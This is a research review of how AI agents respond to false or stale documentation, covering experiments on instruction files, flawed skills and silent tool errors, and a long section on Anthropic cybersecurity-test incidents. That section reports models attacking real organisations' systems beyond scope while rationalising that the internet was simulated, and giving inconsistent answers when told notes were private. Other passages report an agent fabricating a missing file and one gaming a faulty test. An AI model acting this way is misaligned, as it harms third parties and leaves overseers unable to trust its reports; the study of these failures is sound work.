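The researchers wrote 22 tasks, each asking for a fix to a bug that the project's tests could detect. They ran three versions of every task, with the stale line left in place, corrected or removed. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both in Claude Code, each attempted every version five to seven times, for a total of 732 runs. The prompt contained only the bug report, and the harness loaded the instruction file as usual.

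One pyflow bug was a condition that the researchers had reversed, which made one test fail. With the stale line, Sonnet made six tool calls:

1. It searched the code for the fault.
2. It read the relevant code.
3. It corrected the condition.
4. It ran the documented command, `pytest tests/ifds`, and sent the output through `tail`, a program that prints only the last few lines. The folder no longer existed, so the testing program found no tests and exited with an error. But a shell normally reports only whether the last program in such a chain succeeded, and `tail` had, so the call counted as a success.
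5. The printed output did mention that no tests had run. Sonnet tried to run the tests another way, but this didn't settle whether the fix worked.
6. A third attempt confirmed the fix.

The first three calls were the same in all three versions. With the corrected line, Sonnet then needed one call to run the tests, for a total of four. With the line removed, it needed two, for a total of five. All three runs fixed the bug.

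The table gives the results for all the tasks. The tool calls are medians for each task, averaged over the tasks in that project.

| Line | Version | Runs that used the old path | Runs that fixed the bug | Tool calls, Sonnet | Tool calls, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | Stale | 78 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 7.8 | 16.0 |
| Test command (pyflow) | Corrected | 0 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 5.8 | 18.2 |
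| Test command (pyflow) | Removed | 1 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 7.8 | 14.0 |
| Code location (cog) | Stale | 0 of 84 | 84 of 84 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Code location (cog) | Corrected | 0 of 84 | 84 of 84 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| Code location (cog) | Removed | 0 of 84 | 84 of 84 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Procedure (aghub) | Stale | 55 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 7.9 | 12.4 |
| Procedure (aghub) | Corrected | 0 of 80 | 77 of 80 | 6.8 | 11.2 |
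| Procedure (aghub) | Removed | 20 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 7.8 | 10.5 |

The stale lines had no detectable effect on whether agents fixed the bug. In four of the pyflow tasks, all 15 of Sonnet's runs produced the same fix, byte for byte, whichever version of the line they had.

Sonnet made about two more calls per run with the stale test command than with the corrected one, an increase of about a third. This was the only overall difference in effort that the researchers could detect, and it is tentative. Its 95% interval excludes zero, but not after correction for the number of comparisons. Haiku's runs varied too much for them to detect an effect of that size. Even two extra calls may add up, because the harness loads the file in every session and almost every bug fix ends with running the tests.

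More worryingly, agents sometimes checked their work with a test command that ran no tests. Sonnet did this on its first check after the fix in 19 of its 40 runs with the stale command, but in none of its 40 runs with the corrected one. Across both models, 64 of the 80 runs with the stale command included at least one call that ran no tests, and the harness marked none of these calls as errors. In 16 runs, Haiku also discarded the error messages before it could read them. Someone who saw only the result could not have told which of the agents that fixed the bug had been more careful.

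Whether agents used a stale line depended mostly on the task. In cog, the bugs were close to the outdated location, but no task required the file that the stale line named, and no agent went there. In aghub, a vague bug report ("some agent descriptor behavior is wrong") sent agents to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs. When the report named the faulty function and gave its current location, Haiku still went to the old folder in 4 of 20 runs and Sonnet in 12 of 20.

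Of the 133 runs that used an old path, 130 later reached the right place, usually by searching the repository. But only 21 mentioned in the final reply that the line didn't match the repository, none suggested correcting the file, and none of the 732 runs edited an instruction file. The user had asked for a bug fix and might not have wanted other changes, so leaving the file alone is understandable. Failing to mention the mismatch is worse, because the maintainer won't know about it and the next agent will have the same problem. Sonnet reported the missing test folder in 17 of 20 runs where the bug report named the function, and in none of the 20 where the report was vague. It usually discovered the problem while checking its fix in the first group, and much earlier, while reproducing the bug, in the second.

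These results come from three lines, two models from one company and mostly small bugs. The effect of the kind of line also can't be separated from the effect of the project it came from, so the table doesn't show that outdated code locations are harmless in general.

### Why some false lines do more damage

The results for conventions and paths differ largely because following a false path normally causes an error, while following a false convention doesn't. If an agent tries to open a folder that doesn't exist, it sees the error, searches for the right folder and continues. If it uses print in a project that uses logging, the program still runs. All 80 of Claude Code's runs without the extra sentence passed the tests, even though 86.4% of their choices matched the outdated file. More testing wouldn't have helped, because following the outdated conventions didn't break the code.

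The test command falls between the two. It produced an error, but the way the agent ran it hid the error. The outdated requests in Xu, Yin and colleagues' experiment also failed silently, but most agents there never found out, whereas the agent in pyflow did.

A check also gives an agent stronger evidence about an outdated folder path than about an outdated coding convention. If the folder named in the file doesn't exist and a folder with the same tests does, the file is wrong. If the file specifies print and the code uses logging, the check shows that they disagree but not which one the team wants to keep. Claude Code compared the print instruction with the code in nearly every run and followed the instruction.

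The damage from an outdated convention may also spread. Each new module that uses print becomes part of the existing code, so after a few features some modules will use print and others won't. An agent told to follow the code will then have no clear pattern. An outdated path wastes some of each agent's effort but doesn't harm the code.

Fan and colleagues studied how often an inconsistency in a written skill causes an agent to fail when the agent is likely to run into it. They chose 49 inconsistencies from real skills and wrote a task for each, so that the most direct solution would involve the flawed part of the skill. They also made the tasks large enough that doing them without the skill would take more effort. Three models attempted each task three times with no skill, with the flawed skill, and with a version in which the researchers had fixed only that flaw. The first three columns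 of numbers show the average share of automatic checks that the result passed.

| Model | No skill | Flawed skill | Repaired skill | Runs that failed because of the flaw | Runs that met the flaw and recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.4% | 74.1% | 87.7% | 30% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 49.8% | 70.7% | 79.2% | 24% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.9% | 87.0% | 89.3% | 12% | 56% |

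Agents read the skill in 97.1% of the 441 runs with a flawed skill, so the models differed almost entirely in how they responded to the flaw rather than in whether they saw it. The flaw caused a failure in 97 runs (22%). In 155 (35%), agents triggered the flaw but still passed the relevant checks. In 103 (23%), they failed those checks even with the repaired skill. In the remaining 86, they didn't use the flawed part or it made no difference. In ordinary use, flaws would probably cause failures in fewer than 22% of runs, because many tasks would never reach the flaw.

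Documentation that described something the code didn't do caused the most failures, 41 of the 97. In one skill for drawing charts, the instructions require sorting the data first, but an example script never sorts it and still draws a chart. When the documentation and the code specified different behaviour, agents recovered in 13 of 18 runs. These numbers are small, but they fit the same pattern, since a missing step is easy to overlook and leaves no error message.

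Most of this evidence concerns software, where a wrong path or command often produces an error. *Beyond Blind Following* (Fu, 2026) introduced a broader test called MIRAGE, which includes program-generated simulations of navigation, cooking and games. The guidance that agents receive varies separately in accuracy and relevance, which is useful because guidance can be true but unhelpful, or false but harmless, like the outdated location in cog. MIRAGE also includes realistic web tasks with instructions extracted from demonstrations, some of them noisy or incomplete. Fu reports critical failures in current agents under such guidance. This suggests that the problem extends beyond coding, although a navigation agent with a wrong map may travel some distance before it encounters any sign of the error.

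### Correcting or deleting a false line

Maintainers who find a false line can correct it or, with less effort, delete it. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' experiment, correcting the line stopped every agent from using the old path, while deleting it prevented most of this use. In aghub, with the line deleted, agents given a vague bug report still guessed the old folder from the structure of the code in 20 of 80 runs. In pyflow, with the test command deleted, Sonnet needed as many calls to work out how to run the tests as it had needed to recover from the stale command.

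Mohammadi and colleagues made a similar comparison for conventions, with ten trials in each condition. When STYLE.md specified the better practice, the agents used it in 100% of decisions. They used it in 33% with no STYLE.md and in 0% when STYLE.md specified the worse practice. The researchers conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than leaving it in place.

The 33% is surprisingly low, because the existing code showed the better practice throughout. Agents evidently don't copy the conventions in existing code very reliably, even when no document contradicts it. Xu and Wu didn't test agents without an instruction file, so some of their agents' choices might have failed to match the code anyway. But without a file, the share that matched would surely have been well above 4.2%, since each choice had two main options and their projects used both.

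Deletion is riskier when the agent can't find the information anywhere else. An agent without a test command can still look for the tests, but it can only guess a missing arbitrary number or ask for it. In a separate experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues removed values that the code depended on and observed whether agents admitted they were stuck. Claude Opus did so in all eight runs, Fable in six, Sonnet in two and Haiku in one. GPT-5 in Codex and GLM-5.2 in another harness never did. In three runs, Haiku created the missing file and made up its contents.

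A flawed document's usefulness also depends on how much of it is wrong. STYLE.md was wrong on all ten contested practices, so agents did better without it. The flawed skills in Fan and colleagues' experiment were mostly correct, and all three models scored 18 to 21 percentage points higher with them than with no skill. Deleting a whole skill because of one inconsistency would therefore have done more harm than leaving it unchanged.

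Correcting a skill can also lower an agent's score. Among the 103 runs where agents failed the relevant checks with both versions of a skill, the repaired version scored higher in 38 and lower in 28, with an average drop of 38 percentage points in those 28. Fan and colleagues think this is because a small edit can change the steps an agent takes. Some of these differences may also be due to chance, since agents don't do exactly the same thing each time.

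Someone also has to know the line is false before they can correct it. Agents are well placed to tell them, and asking agents to do so seems to be enough, at least for conventions. Codex reported conflicts in 2 of 80 runs without Xu and Wu's extra sentence and in all 80 with it.

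## Whether agents notice and believe contrary evidence

An agent can report a false line only if it notices evidence against it. This is harder than the payment example suggests, because the reply with the amount 2500 looks like any other successful reply and doesn't mention the manual. The agent has to compare 2500 with the amount it would expect from the manual, realise that they conflict, and take the number seriously enough to change its plan. If the reply is wrong instead, the agent should notice that.

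### Errors that arrive without a message

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how much agents depend on error messages. In 1,920 trials, six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated services, such as a file system, a travel booking site and a trading platform. In four fifths of the trials, Kraishan's software was set to introduce one fault partway through. Three kinds of fault produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The fourth kind altered a successful reply without producing a message, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

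Another language model read what each agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It wasn't told which trials contained a fault.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| An error message | 936 | 91.3% |

The rates for the three kinds of error message were within half a point of each other, although a timeout calls for a retry and a missing tool calls for a new plan. Agents therefore seem to react to the presence of an error message, whatever its kind. A harness that marks a failed check as a success, as happened when the pyflow test command ran no tests, removes the signal they respond to best.

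Agents complained about 58.8% of wrong results but also about 26.8% of correct ones, so they would catch some wrong results by luck. A complaint is only 2.2 times as likely when the value is wrong as when it is right. By Bayes' rule, if 5% of values are wrong, a complaint raises the chance of an error to about 10%. The check in the earlier calculation was much better, since it was 18 times as likely to contradict a wrong line as a right one.

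All six models belonged to families where one version reasons at length before answering, so Kraishan could compare each reasoning model with its ordinary sibling. The reasoning models noticed problems less often, by 9.3 percentage points on average, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. They were no more likely to finish in the right state. Taken individually, only the Qwen pair showed a clear difference in noticing. The judge also counted a problem as missed if the agent noticed it but didn't say so, which could understate how often reasoning models noticed problems if they mentioned some only in their private reasoning.

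A wrong value rarely changed what the agent did to the simulated service. After a silent fault, 60.4% of trials ended in the same state as a run without faults, while two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state 63.3% of the time. In many cases the agent only had to read the value and pass it on, so the harm was that it gave the user wrong information. None of the six models was among the strongest available, and the judge agreed with a human reader on only 86% of sampled trials, so the exact rates are less reliable than the large gap between them.

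### Silent errors in shopping tasks

Kraishan's agents encountered faults at different points, depending on their earlier actions. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) started every model from the same point. They recorded runs of nine online shopping workflows, such as recommending products and coaching live sellers, and cut each recording off just after an important value. They made three versions of each of the 167 histories: one with the correct value, one with a visible failure, and one with a plausible wrong value. Ten models then continued from these histories. A model that repeated the original tool call would get the correct value.

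In one example, a viewer mostly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. The tool that describes viewers should return "local sports" but returns "blockchain". If an agent believes the tool, it will recommend the wrong products, and no error message will appear.

| Value in the history | Agent noticed and responded | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | – | 72% to 83% |
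| Visible failure | 47% to 59% | 51% to 56% |
| Plausible but wrong | 21% to 34% | 28% to 40% |

The ranges cover all ten models. Claude Opus 4.8 did best with wrong values, but it still completed only about half as many tasks as it did with correct ones. The rates of noticing are lower than Kraishan's partly because Zhang and colleagues used a stricter definition, which required the agent to identify the anomaly and do something about it.

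Agents that noticed a wrong value often still failed their tasks. Those that called the original tool again completed 65.5% of their tasks, and those that didn't completed 38.7%. Few agents made that call (147 of about 1,575 runs), and only 87 of the 147 got the correct value back. Some of those still failed. One agent recovered the correct timestamps and used them in its next call, but then changed its own definition of the session's opening and chose the wrong comment. When Zhang and colleagues added a step prompting three of the models to question each result, the rate of noticing rose much more than the rate of success.

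An agent can reason well and still miss a wrong value. The researchers chose wrong values that looked plausible, and "blockchain" looks odd only to someone who knows what the viewer watches. Agents noticed 34% of the wrong numbers but only 10% of the categories that were too broad or too narrow. If a tool is usually right and its answers look normal, repeating every call mostly wastes time. The T-shirt order is a good check largely because the agent knows what T-shirts cost.

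When the failures were visible, though, the agents had an explicit sign that a value was missing and still failed to respond properly in about half of the runs, so a lack of clues can't explain those results.

### Evidence that agents have but can't interpret

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, studied agents that collect their own evidence. The researchers built simulated organisms with three outside signals, three measurable traits and 20 genes that switch each other on and off. Each diseased organism had one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. All the names were invented, so the agents couldn't rely on prior knowledge.

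An agent could run up to 31 experiments, such as blocking a gene or increasing its activity, and see how the traits changed. It then had to name the fault and propose a treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty to health but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also restored all 20 and correctly diagnosed 35%. A treatment can work by compensating for a fault somewhere else in the network. Similarly, an agent could get refunds working by multiplying every amount by 100, then report a bug in the service when the error was in the manual.

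Missing evidence wasn't the main cause of the wrong diagnoses. In 43 of the 60 organisms, more than one fault fitted the initial symptoms, and at least one experiment could separate the true fault from another candidate. Agents ran such an experiment in 91% of their sessions on these organisms, usually with many experiments left, but diagnosed the fault correctly in only 30% of those sessions. In one session, an agent suspected the gene G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result fitted the true fault better than it fitted G008. The agent ran another 14 experiments, still blamed G008, and then found a treatment that worked.

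Gogleva and colleagues gave seven models evidence from real sessions, with decreasing amounts of help, to find out where the reasoning failed. In the easiest version, the model saw one result, two candidate faults and the result expected from each fault. In the harder versions, it saw the complete record of a session.

| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, both candidates and their predictions | 97% to 100% |
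| Complete record, both candidates and their predictions | 88% to 100% |
| Complete record and both candidates | 51% to 74% |
| Complete record only | 37% to 77% |
| Its own live investigation | 9% to 58% |

The models could find the decisive experiment in a long record and interpret it correctly when told what each candidate hypothesis predicted. They did much worse when they had to work out the predictions themselves. When the researchers assigned a model a hypothesis and showed it a decisive result against that hypothesis, the model abandoned it at least 94% of the time.

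The models also often misread uninformative results. The test included 43 results for which the two faults predicted almost the same value, so the right answer was "undetermined". The models gave that answer only 30% to 53% of the time and usually picked the fault whose prediction was numerically closer. When they were assigned a hypothesis in another version of the test, they abandoned it because of such a result in 5 to 13 of the 43 cases. An agent that made this mistake with the payment service might reject a correct manual because of an order of unknown size.

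Agents made the correct diagnosis more often when they had pushed the faulty gene or signal both up and down (71%) than when they had pushed it in only one direction (4%). Pushing in both directions may be a good way to test a suspicion, but agents that already suspected the right cause may also have tested it more thoroughly.

The agents may have failed to recognize the contrary evidence rather than ignored it, because it was hard to work out what results a candidate fault would produce without a map of the network. The researchers identified the decisive experiments using complete knowledge of the network, which the agents didn't have. For comparison, they wrote a program that knew the form of the equations and blocked and boosted every gene in turn, and it diagnosed only 10% of the medium organisms.

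Most documents are easier to test because they imply specific results that an agent can check. If the manual says amounts are in dollars, a $25 order should come back as 25, whereas it would come back as 2500 if amounts were in cents. This is close to the version of the task where models made almost no mistakes. The harder versions better indicate what happens when a document describes how the parts of a large system affect each other and the agent can only observe the final output.

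### A false statement about internet access

Models can also repeatedly see clear evidence against an official statement and still trust the statement. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents, covering seven runs, in which models reached the real internet and gained access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic had asked the models to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional organisation's computers. The prompt stated that the models had no internet access, but this was false because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the test environment.

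The people who wrote the statement believed it, so it was an ordinary documentation error, and one the models could check. The statement came in the prompt, where instructions carry the most weight under the instruction hierarchy, while the models' later observations came as tool results.

Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet about 30 actions into a run of nearly 1,900. Early on, it remarked that one site's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". It then reasoned that, if so, its plan would be a real attack and therefore unacceptable, but it concluded that the internet was probably simulated. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its reasons included security certificates from issuers it didn't recognise and a system date in 2026. Both the certificates and the date were genuine, but they presumably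 looked wrong to the model because its training data ended earlier.

From then on, Mythos 5 treated almost everything it saw as part of the exercise, and described many real websites as a very elaborate simulation. To find out whether the model could have recognised the evidence, Anthropic showed the tool results from the run one at a time to fresh instances of the same model, without the earlier conversation.

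An unreleased research model investigated more carefully. When the computer it was supposed to attack shut down on schedule, it looked for the target elsewhere and found the internet. It then spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether this internet was real. A certificate authority exactly matched the real one, but some replies seemed too fast to have travelled over a real network, and a well-known public storage folder was missing. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

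| How the model classified its observations | Mythos 5 | Research model, while testing |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 1% | 31% |
| Simulated | 72% | 38% |
| Ambiguous | – | 24% |
| Took no position | 27% | 7% |
| Real, according to fresh instances | 79% | 66% |

When Anthropic replayed the testing period, the research model concluded 75% of the time that the internet was simulated, so its original conclusion wasn't just bad luck. Running its own tests didn't protect it from the false statement, because it also had to interpret the results.

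The gap between 1% and 79% somewhat overstates the bias. The fresh instances had to say whether each result came from a real system, while Mythos 5 was working on a task and often had no reason to mention it. The fresh instances also hadn't read that there was no internet access. A model that has read this should need more evidence before it calls a result real, but how much more is an open question.

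### Honest error, commitment or rationalisation

On the most charitable reading, the models made an honest mistake. They had an explicit statement from the people running the test, and such exercises often include realistic details, so a few convincing websites were weak evidence against that statement. Anthropic also points out that many of its training environments are simulations, which may have taught its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

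That justifies believing the statement strongly at first, but not continuing to believe it for hundreds of steps. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the network is simulated, then makes ten independent observations that are each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds fall to about 1 to 10, so the statement is probably false. The models avoided this conclusion by supposing that the simulation was good enough to produce anything they might see. No observation can count against a perfect replica, but anyone designing a hacking exercise is very unlikely to build a perfect replica of the internet.

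A second explanation is that the model becomes committed to a course of action. Anthropic paused copies of Mythos 5's run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it settled on its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and later to almost zero, even though the evidence that the internet was real kept growing. The share rose again to about 40% after the harness replaced the long history with a summary for the second time. This suggests that the history was suppressing the model's doubt, although the first summary had no such effect.

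In another test, Anthropic inserted a reminder that the model should interact only with systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came after the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Similarly, Xu, Yin and colleagues found that an instruction to read the documentation worked when placed beside the request but not at the start of the conversation. Because a reminder is a rule, Anthropic's test shows directly how quickly the model's own activity overrides an instruction, but only indirectly how that activity affects its beliefs.

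The third explanation is rationalisation, in which the model adopts whatever belief lets it finish the task. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic edited the last tool result before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, making the result look more clearly real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the model had been acting on an honest belief that nothing was real, weakening that belief should have made it more cautious.

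Its answers to questions were also inconsistent. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its ordinary answers, but in 27% when told the answer was a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1% or 2% when asked to justify continuing, though nothing else had happened in between.

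Even a 5% chance of doing $100,000 of damage to a stranger should have stopped the model, because the expected loss was $5,000 and the alternative was to leave a test exercise unsolved. So whatever the model believed, part of the failure was in how it acted on that belief.

Rationalisation doesn't explain everything either. Anthropic added one line to a tool result, saying that the machine was a live host on the public internet and not a replica. The model abandoned the original route in every replay, although in 22% of them it searched for a simulated way to do the same thing. If the model had only been rationalising, it could have dismissed this line as part of the simulation too. The result also resembles Kraishan's, since the model ignored evidence that it had to interpret but responded to a plain statement. It followed that statement over the prompt, even though the statement came from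 a tool result.

Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal activations for signs that the model doubted what it wrote. One tool turns these activations into short descriptions in ordinary language. The model called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them (19%) the description indicated that something was real. But the tool's descriptions can be false, and Anthropic regards these results as only weakly suggestive. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of reasoning dishonestly.

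The research model fits the charitable reading better, though imperfectly. It tested its beliefs, and when asked afterwards whether its reasoning had been biased, it always conceded at least part of the point. In 28% of its answers, it also changed its mind and concluded that the internet was real. It seems to have been motivated by the task. A model with no acceptable way to stop has a reason to believe whatever lets it continue. When Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end a broken exercise without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding that its target had shut down.

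Commitment seems the best-supported explanation for why Mythos 5's doubts faded, but its actions didn't change, which suggests that its stated belief was at least partly an excuse. The false statement gave both models a defensible starting point, and their arguments would have been harder to make without it.

### What Anthropic changed its mind about

Anthropic's first account, in July, was more favourable to the models. It described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", and said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that what they encountered was simulated. In September, Anthropic concluded that the reasoning had been biased, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said. A model's explanation of why it trusted a document is therefore weak evidence of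 its actual reason.

The July account also treated it as encouraging that the research model eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It may have stopped eventually anyway, since a small chance at each step adds up over a long run, but Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. When the researchers began the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it stopped every time.

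The September figures are also uncertain, because Anthropic used language models to classify most of the reasoning and answers and couldn't check all of the classifications by hand. It is most confident in comparisons between conditions, such as the experiment with the edited tool result, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect both conditions about equally. The 1% for Mythos 5 is less certain because it comes from classifying spontaneous remarks, whereas the 79% comes from direct questions. Grading errors could shift either number, but probably not enough to close the 78-point gap.

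### When the model believes the evidence

An agent can accept the evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. When asked, it said 89% of the time that the company was real, but 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. It reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise because the exercise network could reach it.

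Contrary evidence only helps if it bears on the belief that the agent is relying on. More evidence that the company was real made no difference to Opus 4.7, because the model already believed that, but evidence about permission changed its behavior. In replays, it interacted with the company's system about 69% of the time. This fell to 23% when the system displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when a message from the operator prohibited it. When the researchers asked who had granted permission, the model always conceded that nobody had.

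A similar problem appeared in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent judged at one point that the code-hosting site GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but apparently still thought the developers there were part of the test. Correcting the false statement about internet access would therefore not have fully solved the problem.

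Newer models do better, with some exceptions. Anthropic showed Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. Opus 5 declined to proceed every time and Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, compared with 23% for Mythos 5. At the corresponding point in the research model's run, however, Opus 5 almost always went ahead. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right, so the results are hard to interpret.

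Suspecting a test has also become more common. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a real choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The model was correct that these were tests. cheema complains that Anthropic reports little about how this belief changes the model's behaviour.

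Anthropic's constitution for its models, which cheema quotes, allows a model to suspect that it is being tested but calls it "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real". This is sensible advice for an agent that doubts a document, because the agent can follow it without first settling what is true. Mythos 5 could have kept believing the prompt and still stopped, since stopping would have done very little harm if the internet was simulated.

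## When the document should prevail over observed behaviour

Suppose the agent works for the payment company instead of the shop and finds the same conflict, where the manual lists amounts in dollars but the service returns them in cents. The trial call correctly shows that the service uses cents. But if the company promised its customers amounts in dollars, the service has a bug and the manual is correct.

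The shop's agent must send cents either way, because the refunds have to work today. It should still report the mismatch, because if the company later changes the service to match its manual, a program that sends 2500 for a $25 shirt will refund $2,500.

### Specifications

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* sets out Turner's distinction between a model of a system and a specification for it. The two can contain the same information, but people revise a model when the system doesn't match it, and revise the system when it doesn't match its specification. In Turner's words, "something is a specification when it is given correctness jurisdiction over an artefact".

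People decide whether a document serves as a specification, so an agent can't always tell from the text alone. The sentence "Amounts are in dollars" could come from the payment company's specification or from the notes of a developer who had tried the service. Turner also calls the definition an idealisation, because people revise specifications, for example when one doesn't capture what the clients wanted. The owners' intentions therefore take priority over the specification, which in turn takes priority over the program.

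A failed test therefore shows that a program and a document disagree, but not which one to change. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2007), in *iComment*, give a rough idea of how often the document is right. They compared programmers' comments with the code in four large programs, including Linux and the Mozilla browser. Their tool covered comments about when one function may call another and about locks, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. Of the 60 genuine mismatches they found, they judged the code wrong in 33 and the comment wrong in 27. Developers had confirmed 19 of these judgements, 12 of them bugs in the code.

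In two of the confirmed cases, an agent that saw only the comment and the call couldn't have told whether the code or the comment was wrong. In Linux, a comment above a function required any caller to hold a lock, and another function called it without one. This was a bug, and the developers fixed it. In Mozilla, a similar comment required a lock that another function released just before its call. The developers replied that they should have removed the comment.

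Comments that state a requirement resemble specifications more than most documentation does, so an ordinary README is probably right less often. But an agent that always sided with the code would have been wrong in about half of these cases.

### One mismatch, two readings

*DocPrism* (2025), which presents a tool for finding such mismatches, gives an example from the open-source project Hoppscotch. According to a comment, a function returns the number of top-level collections a team has, calculated as "highest OrderIndex + 1", where the order index is a collection's position in the list. The code returns the highest index without adding 1.

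If a team has three collections and positions start at 0, the highest index is 2. The formula in the comment correctly gives 3, but the code returns 2, so the code has a bug. If positions start at 1, the highest index is 3. The code then correctly returns 3 while the formula gives 4, and an agent that changed the code to match the comment would create a bug.

Looking at the stored positions may not settle the question. Even if they start at 0, every caller might add 1 to the function's result to find the place for a new collection. The program would then work even though the function returns the wrong count. If the agent changed the function to match its comment, the next collection would go to position 4 instead of 3.

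The agent should therefore look at the callers. If they all add 1, the program depends on the current behaviour and the comment needs correcting. If some add 1 and others don't, at least one caller is probably wrong however the team resolves the mismatch.

The change history can also help. If the function once added 1, a developer may have moved that step into the callers and forgotten to update the comment. But if the step disappeared in a large clean-up that wasn't supposed to change behaviour, that suggests a bug. If the code never added 1, the history is less useful, because either the comment or the code could have been wrong from the start.

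If the evidence is still mixed, the agent can ask the owner what the function is for. This is better than asking whether the comment is correct, because the owner might answer that by rereading the comment.

### Documentation and tests that copy a bug

Documentation written from the code can't help with a mismatch like this, because it will describe the bug as accurately as everything else. Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, tested this with a small program that allows or denies requests. Each rule has a priority, but the program ignores the priorities and applies the first matching rule in the list. The researchers stipulated that the intended behaviour was for the rule with the highest priority to win, and for a denial to beat a permission of equal priority.

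For example, one rule might let all staff open the payroll folder, while another of equal priority keeps interns out. The program lets an intern in if the rule for all staff comes first, although it is meant to keep interns out whatever the order.

The researchers asked Flash-lite, a small Google model, to add a function that handled rules as intended. They ran the task with no documentation, with documentation from OpenWiki (a tool that documents code for coding agents), and with their own description of the intended behaviour.

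| Documentation | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 4 |
| OpenWiki's account of what the program does | 0 of 4 |
| Description of what the program should do | 4 of 4 |

OpenWiki correctly reported that the program follows the order of the list and ignores priority. The agent that read this reproduced the defect.

The accurate documentation did no harm compared with no documentation. The result was nearly inevitable, since only the third description contained the intended behaviour, and the researchers had written it by hand knowing the answer. No tool that reads only the code could have supplied it. But real projects also have intentions that aren't evident from the code, and an agent can't recover them by testing the code more carefully.

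In a larger experiment, Arman and Molybog gave agents real problem reports and access to the source code. On 58 tasks, agents solved 33 with only the report and the code, and 29 when they also had a short description of the file, a difference that could be due to chance. Documentation that repeats readable code seems to add little. Documentation is valuable when it explains intent, which an agent can't confirm by reading the code.

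Tests written from code can copy its bugs, just as tests written from a manual can copy its errors. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, put faults into 145 past changes to three scientific software projects and had a language model write tests for the faulty versions. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% caught the fault, failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code. Existing test generators would normally discard the tests that caught the fault, because they keep only tests that pass on the code they are given.

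A test that enforces a fault fails when somebody fixes the fault, which looks to an agent like evidence that the fix broke something. Between 83% and 91% of these tests still enforced their fault after later changes to the project. The researchers used only faults that the projects' own tests had missed, so the percentages don't apply to bugs in general.

Models can also write tests from the document without seeing the code. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) tried this with five models on ten real bugs. The models' tests agreed more with the written requirements than with the software. However, the researchers had derived those requirements from the eventual bug fixes, which ensured that the documents were correct. If a document were wrong, tests written from it would produce false alarms.

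A test can be wrong even if it runs. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes an agent that bypassed a web framework's normal event handling to pass a faulty test. The paper treats this as a faulty specification rather than misbehaviour, since the agent built what the test required.

### When the owner is mistaken

The owner's answer can settle what the software is for, but owners can also be wrong about how it works. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the reply was lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice.

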